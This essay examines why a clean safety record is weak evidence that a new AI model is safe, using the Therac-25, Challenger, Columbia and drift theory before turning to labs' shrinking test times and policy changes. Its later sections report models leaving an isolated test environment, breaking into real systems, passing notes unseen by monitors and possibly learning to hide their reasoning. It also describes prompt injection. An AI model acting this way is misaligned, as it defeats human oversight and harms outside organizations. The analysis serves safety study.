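A lab can't safely avoid these problems by testing whether a model misbehaves when it has a real chance to do serious damage, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. A lab that relies on a model's good motives gives the model options that could end in people losing control of it, and trusts it to reject them. The only direct way to check whether it will is to offer it those options for real. If the model takes one and people lose control, they can't correct the mistake and try again.

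A lab has to train and test a model where misbehavior would be harmless, then infer what the model would do where misbehavior would be catastrophic. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes." The generalization has to hold again each time a model faces a new kind of dangerous situation. As models become more capable, there are also fewer harmless situations to test them in. For example, a model that is weak at hacking is safe to test on an ordinary network, but one that is very good at it may not be. The lab can avoid the danger by staging a fake opportunity to misbehave, but a model that recognizes tests may detect that the opportunity is fake.

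Carlsmith does not think this makes the problem hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob, who has never had the chance to kill him, would not do so if he could. Engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. A lab's model also only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, and the lab can study how its behavior changes from one kind of harmless situation to another. If a model behaves well the first time the danger is real, that is meaningful evidence about the lab's methods.

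These examples depend on knowledge that labs mostly lack. Anyone judging Bob can draw on a lifetime of experience with friends, many of whom have had chances to do harm. The engineers behind the moon landing were working with well-understood physics and had flown a rehearsal that covered almost everything except the landing. Carlsmith expects, however, that researchers could learn about AI behavior quickly, because they can repeat experiments on a model thousands of times, which they could not do with a person.

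### Safeguards that hid a fault

The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) found that its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had reused software from earlier machines. One of these, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks to stop it if something was wrong. AECL relied more on software in the Therac-25 and did not duplicate all of this hardware.

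The Therac-20 had the same software error that caused two of the Therac-25's overdoses, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. The engineering magazine Create explains that if an operator switched from X-rays to electrons within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting up, a turntable could end up in the wrong position. On the Therac-20 this blew a fuse, but the Therac-25 went ahead with the treatment. The Therac-20's record without injuries was partly due to its interlocks, so that record could not have revealed the fault, though a log of blown fuses might have.

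The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It estimated, without justification, a one in 100 billion chance that the computer would select the wrong beam energy. The first Therac-25 machines ran from 1983, apparently without incident, so the model built up a clean record of its own. When the first patient said in 1985 that the machine had burned her, the technician told her this was not possible.

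AECL kept citing the clean record after it had ended. In February 1986 it told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, even though it had learned of an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous July and had blamed a faulty switch. Leveson and Turner concluded that software is safe or unsafe only within the system in which people use it.

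A safety record may also not carry over when a model's safeguards change. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards than Fable 5.1, so a clean year with Fable is weak evidence that Mythos is safe. Conversely, if a lab adds a safeguard that would have stopped past incidents, the old record may make the new model look more dangerous than it is.

### What IEC 61508 requires of past use

Engineers in other industries have rules for deciding when a good history counts. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a plant that overheats. A company may sometimes use a component that nobody has assessed under the standard if it is "proven in use." According to the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), the user needs at least:

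- a formal system for recording failures that separates safe ones from dangerous ones
- a record of the hours in use
- a record of changes to the component's built-in software
- evidence about the manufacturer's quality control
- evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable
- proof that someone regularly updates and reviews the reliability data

The automation company Omron also notes that, under the standard, claimed failure rates need a sufficient statistical basis, and assessors must consider how complex and novel the design is and what would happen if it failed.

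Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, thought the rules for software were too loose because they required only "sufficiently similar" use. He imagined a temperature sensor with more than half a million hours of operation and no dangerous failures. The maker has to replace some of its chips, shows that the new ones run the old instructions the same way, and sells the sensor to a new kind of plant. The old plants had occasional bursts of extreme heat, after which they shut down and the sensor restarted. The new plant runs that hot for a few hours every day. The new chips report errors more often in the heat, and the error reports fill a small area of memory that the restarts used to clear. As a result, the sensor fails about every two weeks, although the standard allows only one failure in about ten years.

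Every part of that sensor was within its specification, and the assessor thought the two uses were similar enough. Ladkin wrote that statisticians would also require the software to receive the same mix of inputs as before and the maker to be certain of detecting every failure. If both conditions hold, then by the rule of three, 300,000 hours without failure are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the sensor fails less than once in 100,000 hours. The next level of the standard is ten times stricter and would take 3 million hours.

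IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a later technical specification on reused software, allows proven-in-use claims only for the lower two of the standard's four safety levels. These rules cover existing software in a new application, whereas a new frontier model is itself a new component, with new users and often new access. The standard was not written for such models, and labs do not claim to follow it. But an engineer who applied it to them would not accept an older model's clean safety record as proof that a newer one is safe.

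### The case for learning from gradual deployment

Much of this evidence comes from failures, but most successors to safe systems do not fail. OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems in steps and learning from each before building the next. OpenAI argues that a lab cannot foresee every way people will use or misuse a model, so the best time to find out is while the model is too weak to do great damage. On this view, a lab that kept its models secret until they were very powerful would have to learn everything at once, when mistakes would do the most harm.

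Successive models also have a lot in common, since the same staff build them with similar methods and data. Anthropic makes what it calls a continuity argument, that no earlier model showed signs of consistently pursuing bad aims, so its way of building models probably does not tend to produce such aims. Anthropic has also trained misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment.

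Anthropic gave the argument from continuity with earlier models less weight for Mythos Preview than it had before, because the jump in ability from its predecessor was unusually large. The company's experiments with misaligned models also used models much weaker than Mythos Preview. Shared methods can also carry mistakes from one model to the next. In about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's training episodes, a technical error exposed its private reasoning to the programs that scored it, which could have taught it to hide its thoughts. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

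Behavior does seem to change less than ability from one model to the next. In Anthropic's tests of behavior, the later Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview, about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, another recent model, and better than all of Anthropic's other earlier models. These results give some support for expecting a new model to behave much like recent ones, but they also show that a newer model does not always behave better.

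The strongest reply to the ability-times-tendency example is that a weak model can still misbehave in small ways. Suppose that each of the twelve models had an ability of 0.5 to do minor harm, such as deleting files without permission, and the same tendency to do minor harm as serious harm. The chance of twelve releases without a minor incident would be 3 percent at the higher tendency and 74 percent at the lower one. After such a record, a lab that had initially considered the two tendencies equally likely could put the chance of the higher one at only 4 percent. Its estimate of the serious risk from the stronger model would fall from about 13 percent to about 3.4 percent.

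A weaker model's clean record is evidence about a stronger one only if conduct in small matters predicts conduct in large ones, and that connection may be loose. Carlsmith points out that a model that lies or cheats on its tasks will not necessarily try to take over the world as soon as it can. A model might also avoid petty misbehavior because it expects to be caught, and act differently if it had a good chance of success. Anthropic considered whether a model might stay out of trouble for months for this reason. It thought this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 or anything weaker, because a model that tried would probably have slipped up somewhere.

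Bridges also provide an example of gradual learning that worked. In the 1990s, engineers built cable-stayed bridges with longer and longer spans, and many had trouble with vibrating cables. They added dampers and ties, and American Scientist reported in 2004 that no completed bridge of the type had collapsed catastrophically. London's Millennium Bridge swayed so much when it opened in June 2000 that it closed within three days, and it reopened in 2002 after repairs. These bridges all moved visibly before anyone died, so their owners had time to fix them. But Petroski worried that the repairs were making engineers confident that they could fix any new problem, although they did not yet fully understand the aerodynamics.

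Something similar happened with Mythos Preview. After its staff ran into reckless behavior, Anthropic added training that penalized it. All the severe incidents of that kind that the company saw involved earlier versions. This is good evidence that a lab can learn from limited use if problems first appear in a form that people notice and can survive. Each step in ability also has to be small enough that new problems resemble old ones, and the lab needs time to correct one model before it releases the next. If the lab also gives the new model wider access or removes a safeguard at release, it loses part of the benefit of a small step.

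Labs meet these conditions to varying degrees. The step from Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5.5 was modest in biology and chemistry, but the step from Fable 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 was substantial and took only ten weeks. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has suggested that current assessments of models' motives are not yet critical, because a model at the level of Mythos Preview seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever its motives. If that is because such models are not capable enough to cause one, this reassurance will weaken as models improve. Anthropic expects that a much more capable model with the same tendencies as Mythos Preview would be riskier, and concludes that its safeguards must improve faster than they have so far.

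## How organizations turn success into thinner precautions

A lab may be weakening its existing safeguards even if it knows that a stronger model needs stronger ones. Organizations usually trim a precaution a little at a time rather than abandon it outright, and each cut can look like good management.

Suppose a lab has a team spend ten working days reading a new model's transcripts before every release. The review obviously delays the release and keeps the team from other work, but its benefit is hard to see when the team finds nothing serious. So after a quiet release, someone asks whether eight days would be enough. The next release also goes well, eight days becomes normal, and the next proposed cut starts from there. If the lab cuts the review by a fifth after each of six releases, it ends up at just over two and a half days.

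Few people would have agreed to that cut in one step, and the six releases gave little reason for it. If one release in 50 had a serious problem that only the full review would catch, there would still be an 89 percent chance that none of the six had one. Ten days may have been too long, and some of the cut may have been sensible, but six releases without a known problem are too few to tell.

### Fine-tuning and drift

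In *Challenger* (1988), Starbuck and Milliken called this kind of trimming "fine-tuning." Engineers' and managers' goals partly conflict, because engineers tend to want a margin for whatever they don't understand, while managers have to meet budgets and deadlines. Both groups try to learn from experience, and each success makes the margin look larger than necessary. People also get used to conditions that once worried them. Starbuck and Milliken argued that fine-tuning lowers the chance of success and continues until there is a serious failure.

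If they are right, a safety record can be longest when it is most misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spacecraft's first flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and that trimming precautions raises the risk by 20 percent with every flight. About two thirds of such programs would complete 24 flights safely, but the 25th would have a risk of about 8 percent, 80 times that of the first. Laplace's rule would put that risk at about 4 percent, because it assumes that the risk stays the same.

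In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a similar movement that doesn't require anyone to feel safe. He pictured everyday work as a space with three edges. Past one edge the company goes broke, past another the staff have more work than they can bear, and past the third they lose control of the hazard. Managers push the work away from the first edge by cutting costs, and staff push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do things. Both pushes tend to move the work toward the third.

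People may not notice precautions getting thinner because dangerous systems usually have several layers of defense, so breaking one has no visible effect. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. People in different parts of the business had separately dealt with passenger numbers, truck loads, time pressure and docking, and none of them could see how much of the safety margin the others had already used. Rasmussen thought that without the final trigger in such a case, something else would very likely have set off the accident later.

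He didn't think adding margin was a reliable answer, because people adapt to it. Safety campaigns counter drift only while they last. He preferred to show people where the limits are, and suggested that working close to a known limit may be safer than keeping a large margin that pressure erodes unpredictably.

Starbuck and Milliken's explanation depends on success changing what people believe, but in Rasmussen's model, pressure to reduce cost and effort is enough to erode precautions. A lab's staff could still worry about a danger while deadlines led them to shorten the tests for it. Better statistics about the danger might correct a false belief, but they would do little to relieve the deadline pressure.

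### The seals on Challenger's boosters

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of a known departure from safety standards because nothing has yet gone wrong. She developed it in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets.

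In *An Accident Rooted in History*, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to a 1977 test. The booster joint was designed to close more tightly under pressure, but it opened in the test. An engineer at NASA's Marshall center wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable." Thiokol, which made the boosters, didn't believe the test showed a significant problem.

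Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one of them, the deepest damage ever found on a main ring in that kind of joint on a recovered booster. Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight. A year later, Marshall's managers accepted that they could not rely on the backup ring once the joint had opened, and they changed the joint's official classification, but the shuttle kept flying. As more rings came back damaged, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

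Vaughan's *System Effects* explained how engineers could see no emergency in this history. Damage on one flight might be followed by little or none on the next, which convinced them they had fixed the problem. Sometimes the damage exceeded what they had come to expect, but in circumstances so unusual that they thought it unlikely to happen again. Eventually damage was so common that it seemed to show the booster was working as predicted. Every mission also had anomalies on many other parts of the shuttle, so the booster damage did not stand out. NASA did halt flights for problems it recognized as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct.

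The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, attacked this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Officials had noted, he wrote, that the erosion on an earlier flight went only a third as deep as a cut that made a ring fail in an experiment, and they called this "a safety factor of three." Feynman compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge hasn't fallen, but its design has failed and it has no safety factor. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

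Feynman also wrote that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a roulette player already knows the odds, while nobody knew the shuttle's odds and safe flights were some evidence about them. But NASA could learn very little from those flights. Its managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, and its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The 24 safe flights before Challenger's last would happen 79 percent of the time if the engineers were right and almost always if the managers were, so the record was only weak evidence for the managers' estimate, and the erosion should have counted heavily against it.

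The shuttle's record was clean only in the sense that no flight had ended in disaster, and it was full of visible warnings. Challenger is therefore better evidence of how an organization can get used to near misses than of how it behaves when it sees nothing wrong.

The night before the launch, Thiokol engineers warned that cold weather could stop the rings from working. Thiokol executives and Marshall managers rejected their call for a delay, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of the Marshall center. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe this as a reversal of the burden of proof. In principle, someone had to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted a delay had to show that it was unsafe. Ignorance about the rings should have stopped the launch, but it helped the launch go ahead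 because the engineers lacked the data to prove their case. They lacked it partly because nobody had properly analyzed the earlier flights.

Vaughan and the commission disagreed about why nobody higher up intervened. The commission blamed managers for not passing on bad news. Vaughan argued that people throughout NASA knew about the erosion, but senior officials depended on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious it was. She called this structural secrecy. A review could be open and adversarial, as NASA's was, and still approve the flight, because everyone relied on the same analysis.

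### What Columbia repeated

The shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, after a piece of foam from its fuel tank had struck it during launch. A few days later, the program's manager held up a similar piece and discounted the foam strike as a cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

NASA had often seen foam come off before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) states that it may have happened on every mission. The Board found that NASA had tolerated the problem without enough engineering justification and that safety staff had not spoken up. As with the O-rings, each safe return had made the damage seem more normal. Schedule pressure had also returned, along with the belief that the shuttle was routine rather than experimental.

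NASA had tried to learn from Challenger by tracking anomalies, bringing astronauts into management and letting engineers take part in the final reviews before launch. NASA's safety division warned in *Lessons Learned From Challenger* (1988) that organizations forget lessons as their managers and key people change.

Vaughan wrote that nobody could know how much of NASA's decline was due to forgetting during years of safe flights. Some reforms never happened as the commission intended. The new safety office did not get direct authority over safety staff across the agency, and the staff at each center still got their money from the activities they were supposed to check. Political and budget decisions in the White House and Congress undid other improvements.

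### How caution fades after a serious error

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, used NASA's history to develop a theory that caution usually fades. Two accidents at one agency can't show whether that is true, but they also tested the theory on drug companies. They studied all 146 companies that introduced an approved drug in the United States between 1997 and 2004. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of these companies had a serious error. A serious error meant withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, adding a boxed warning to its label, or failing to get a new drug approved.

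The researchers measured a company's attention to safety by its drug testing and its scientific articles about new clinical trials, and its attention to innovation by its patent applications. After a serious error, testing and articles increased and patent applications fell, but both effects then faded. *Why Organizations Forget What They Learn From Failures* (2016), an article by Polidoro that Fernando Fischmann reposted, adds that companies also became more careful about products unrelated to the error. Neither account of the study gives the size or duration of the changes, so a lab could not use either to estimate how fast its own caution might fade.

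Polidoro thinks the decline happens partly because avoiding another error creates a false sense of security. A company that once launched products only after someone had proved them safe starts launching them unless someone proves them unsafe. Pressure from regulators and the public also eases, and new executives arrive with other priorities.

The data are also consistent with a more innocent explanation. A company that has just added a warning to a drug may run trials to answer a specific question, then run fewer once it has the answer. Counts of trials and patents can't distinguish this pattern from complacency. The definition of an error is also broad, since it includes drugs that fail to win approval, which may have hurt nobody outside a trial.

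Other researchers have looked at the same pattern with a simulation. Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, have an organization's attention to safety jump after an error and then shrink at a rate proportional to what is left. If A is attention and T is a time constant, then between errors

dA/dt = −A/T.

If T is 24 months, for example, attention halves about every 17 months. The simulation can show how delays and safety targets affect the cycle, but it isn't evidence that attention really fades, because the equation assumes that it does.

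Liu and Triantis report that Madsen and Desai (2010) found that organizations launching rockets into orbit retained lessons from failure longer than lessons from success. Liu and Triantis's own simulation also suggests that an organization that puts safety first has fewer errors and so learns less from failure. A careful AI lab could face the same difficulty, since its good record would leave it with few failures of its own to study.

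### The diagnosis applied to AI labs

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI labs are already in the period before a disaster. They identify four mechanisms in the Challenger explosion, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and find all four in AI development.

| Mechanism | In the earlier disasters | In AI labs, according to Barkett and colleagues |
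|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule had slipped repeatedly | Competition among labs, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle |
| False assurance from prior success | Shuttles returned safely with damaged seals | Good test scores and uneventful releases seem to confirm both the model and the tests |
| Structural secrecy | Reactor operators handled small faults informally, so nobody analyzed them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach or influence the people who decide on releases |
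| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's certification work | Labs define, carry out and enforce their own safety frameworks |

They add that labs are young and have all four problems at once, while Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737. An organization can also follow every safety procedure and still drift, because a problem may have come to count as normal under those procedures. NASA's staff found it reassuring that they had followed all the rules.

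The absence of disaster is valid evidence of safety, though often weak, so Barkett and colleagues go too far when they call it "logically invalid" to treat it as evidence. Their Boeing case also fits the theory of normalization of deviance less well than Challenger does. The theory is supposed to explain how sincere people come to believe that something dangerous is safe, but Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company overrode them under commercial pressure.

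Barkett and colleagues admit that their argument's main weakness is a lack of direct evidence of normalization inside a lab. Safety researchers have resigned and labs have rewritten their policies, but both would also happen at organizations that were learning and adapting under difficult conditions. They acknowledge that an engineer can measure a worn O-ring, whereas it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behavior is a warning. They also accept that people in AI safety are much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were, though they doubt that awareness is enough.

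They suggest telling learning from normalization by looking at when labs change their policies. Changes due to learning should follow new information about safety, while those due to normalization should follow competitors' moves. This would be a useful test, but it would be hard to apply when a rival's release and a new safety finding arrive in the same month.

In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to a narrower problem in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay quoted by Willison (2025). In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI agent that reads them may obey. Developers know that models are vulnerable to this, but a growing number let agents act on what they have read without a person checking. Usually nothing bad happens, and Rehberger argues that companies mistake this lack of successful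 attacks for strong security.

This fits Vaughan's idea better than much of the broader case against the labs does, because people know about the flaw and are choosing to live with it. In one way the position is worse than NASA's, because engineers could recover a booster and measure the damage, but an agent that nobody has attacked has no damage to measure. The absence of attacks also depends on what attackers find worthwhile, which may change once agents control more money. Rehberger's essay is a warning from an experienced observer, though, and does not measure how many companies have relaxed their precautions or why.

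### Drift without disaster

Investigators studied Challenger, Columbia and the 737 MAX because people died. As with McCammon's avalanche accidents, nobody has counted the organizations that cut precautions and avoided disaster by luck, or that were right to cut them. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare, but researchers tend to study the idea where they expect to find it.

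Hindsight adds to the problem. Rasmussen pointed out that people almost never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by doing exactly what the rules say. An investigator can nearly always find a broken rule after an accident, but could also have found one the day before it.

Feynman's report contains a rare check on this, because he also examined parts of the shuttle that had not caused the accident. The main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but their turbine blades had a history of cracking, and NASA had loosened its rules for them step by step. At first, NASA approved a running time only if two sample engines had run for twice that long without failure. Later, it applied the rule to individual parts. When a test found cracked blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, which removed the factor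 of two. Finally, it stopped counting a crack as a failure unless the blade broke right through.

So the drift affected the engines as well as the part whose failure killed the crew, which suggests that it was common at NASA. It did not lead to disaster in the engines. By the time Feynman wrote, engineers had changed the blades' shape and coating, and the new ones had not cracked so far.

Some organizations seem to avoid drift for a long time. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that do dangerous work with very few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers. They called these high-reliability organizations. The summary of a 1989 World Bank workshop describes them as working both efficiently and safely near the limit of what is safe. Their staff treat small errors as signs of larger trouble, and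 junior people can stop an operation. If this account is right, a long run of success doesn't have to make people careless.

Skeptics such as the sociologist Charles Perrow have argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in some systems however careful people are, because the parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and failures spread too fast to stop. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the safety of American nuclear weapons, which had never exploded by accident, and found a number of alarming close calls. The Berkeley researchers also chose organizations with good records, and some of those may have been lucky. The Columbia board noted that NASA's safety engineering, too, was reputedly the best in the world before the Apollo program.

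Aircraft carriers are also what Hogarth called a "kind" learning environment, because planes land on them many times a day and crews see small mistakes immediately. AI labs get this sort of feedback on common faults, but not on the rare catastrophes they most need to prevent.

Feynman found that the people who checked the shuttle's flight software had not relaxed their standards, although they worked for the same agency and had seen the same 24 safe flights. A separate group tested the programs, looking for mistakes as an adversary would, and treated any error it found late as serious. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests, arguing that they were expensive and no longer necessary so late in the shuttle's history.

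## What labs and evaluators have done as their records grew

Outsiders can't measure how complacent a lab's staff have become, but they can often learn how much time the lab gives its testers, what it promises in its safety framework and which safeguards it leaves off inside the company. Since 2023, labs have loosened some of these precautions and tightened others.

### Shorter tests, and more of them

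In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave people to test new models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) says the time fell from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but two years later sometimes had less than a week with a new model. One tester said that this was when they should be more cautious.

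A shorter test may still be a good one. GPT-4 is only one point of comparison, and its six months of testing may have been unusually long. Automated tests can also do in hours what once took people weeks. Testers know best what a short deadline leaves out, but most testers would like more time whatever the deadline. The cut would be complacent if OpenAI made it only because earlier models had turned out fine. Neither article reports that reason, and both link the cut to competition with rivals.

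Outside evaluators were making the same complaint in the summer of 2026. Some told Axios, for its article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were getting far less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit. Harder tests also cost more. One company wanted to build a cybersecurity test around unpublished software flaws, and its chief executive said a single such flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000.

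Limited time constrains evaluators more as tests get longer. In the cybersecurity exercises where Anthropic's models got into outside systems, each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work. An evaluator with one week and one connection could complete about five of the longest runs, one after another. Five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent, based on the exact 95 percent bound.

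Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these problems all arise because labs let evaluators in voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side." Anthropic has since given some evaluators access similar to an employee's, which may help. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued that outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model could do harm before anyone considers releasing it.

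The range of tests has grown over the same period. Anthropic's first cybersecurity evaluation, in February 2025, used one set of 40 exercises, and the company has added harder sets as its models improved. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for ways around the company's biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic aimed for the system to match the combined findings of hundreds of outside participants by January 2027, and it recorded the goal as complete in October 2026. So a model released in 2026 may face many more tests than GPT-4 did, while the people who interpret the results have less time to think about them.

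### How Anthropic's framework changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, assigned models to safety levels, each with its own safeguards. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

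The company had already loosened some details of the policy by then. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest round three days late and wanted to avoid rushed work. That concern is sensible, since a rushed test can make a model look weaker than it is, but adding three months was more than such a short delay called for.

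In the same entry, Anthropic admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and that another set had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged the missing margin a minimal risk "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale." That argument relied on past models and held only for a time. Eighteen months later, the company considered the jump in ability to Mythos Preview unusually large.

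In May 2025, Anthropic first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, mainly to keep people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. That month it also widened an exemption, so that the standard's security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The company had not yet built up a record under ASL-3, so a clean record under that standard cannot explain the change.

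Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also promised risk reports every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it would grade itself on but did not treat as binding.

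Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The fixed thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve.

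Company statements to the press emphasized rivals more. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead." In the July 2026 version of the policy itself, Anthropic wrote more cautiously that a world where careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace "has not yet arisen," but looked likely enough to prepare for.

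After the change, the blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, but a promise to pause does little to constrain a company that can withdraw it when a pause becomes likely. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

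Later versions restored a little of what the rewrite removed. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and gave its oversight trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. It also says it will keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now.

### Earlier models as evidence, and the case of GPT-2

Labs also rely on evidence from earlier models when they justify a release. Anthropic did so in its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview and again in its August *Risk Report*. It gave this evidence less weight than before in the April assessment, and it did not treat a clean record as enough on its own in either document.

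The record was less clean than it appeared in the April assessment. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic did not find out until August. Anyone counting serious incidents in April would therefore have found none, when there had been at least one. This does not refute the April argument, which was mainly about whether earlier models had consistently pursued bad aims, and Anthropic has found no sign of that in the January case.

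Amodei uses a different kind of record in his November essay. He admits that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but writes that "our track record validates the overall strategy" of competing at the frontier while trying to raise standards. As support, he cites occasions when the company gave up revenue or part of its lead. Those occasions are evidence that its leaders will make commercial sacrifices for safety, but they provide little evidence about whether the next model is safe.

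People can also draw the wrong lesson from a record of warnings. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Since then, skeptics have brought up GPT-2 when a lab says a new model is dangerous.

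OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model after a nine-month delay and no disaster followed, so the delay probably did not prevent one. A false alarm is a reason to trust a lab's warnings somewhat less. But GPT-2 could only write text, often badly, so its harmlessness is almost no evidence that a system able to attack computer networks for a day without help is safe. Someone who dismisses a new warning because of GPT-2 is relying on a weak model's clean record, just as a complacent lab would.

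Some warnings may have come too early. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their risks, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the same proposal makes sense now. If he is right, someone who correctly rejected the proposal in 2023 could be badly wrong to reject it in 2026.

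### What labs had assumed before the 2026 incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The company had been relying on the isolation. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test, and reports that the company's monitoring failed to flag the agents' activity. The agents had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand.

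The disclosure led Anthropic to begin a review of its own tests on July 23. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, the company had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret information.

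Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding with the partner that built the exercises had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards it puts on public models, to measure what the models could do without them. That is a sound way to measure ability as long as the test environment is sealed, but nobody had properly checked that it was.

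Anthropic also admitted to a broader mistake. It wrote that an exercise with made-up targets "may appear to be low-risk," but that a capable model can be a substantial threat even without access to anything sensitive. When the company's first cybersecurity tests began in 2025, the worst likely result of a poorly isolated exercise was presumably a wasted run. The models had since become far more capable, and its precautions had not kept up.

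The three incidents involved only six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 96 percent chance of missing all six. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. For months, the company's record in these tests looked clean because nobody had searched it thoroughly.

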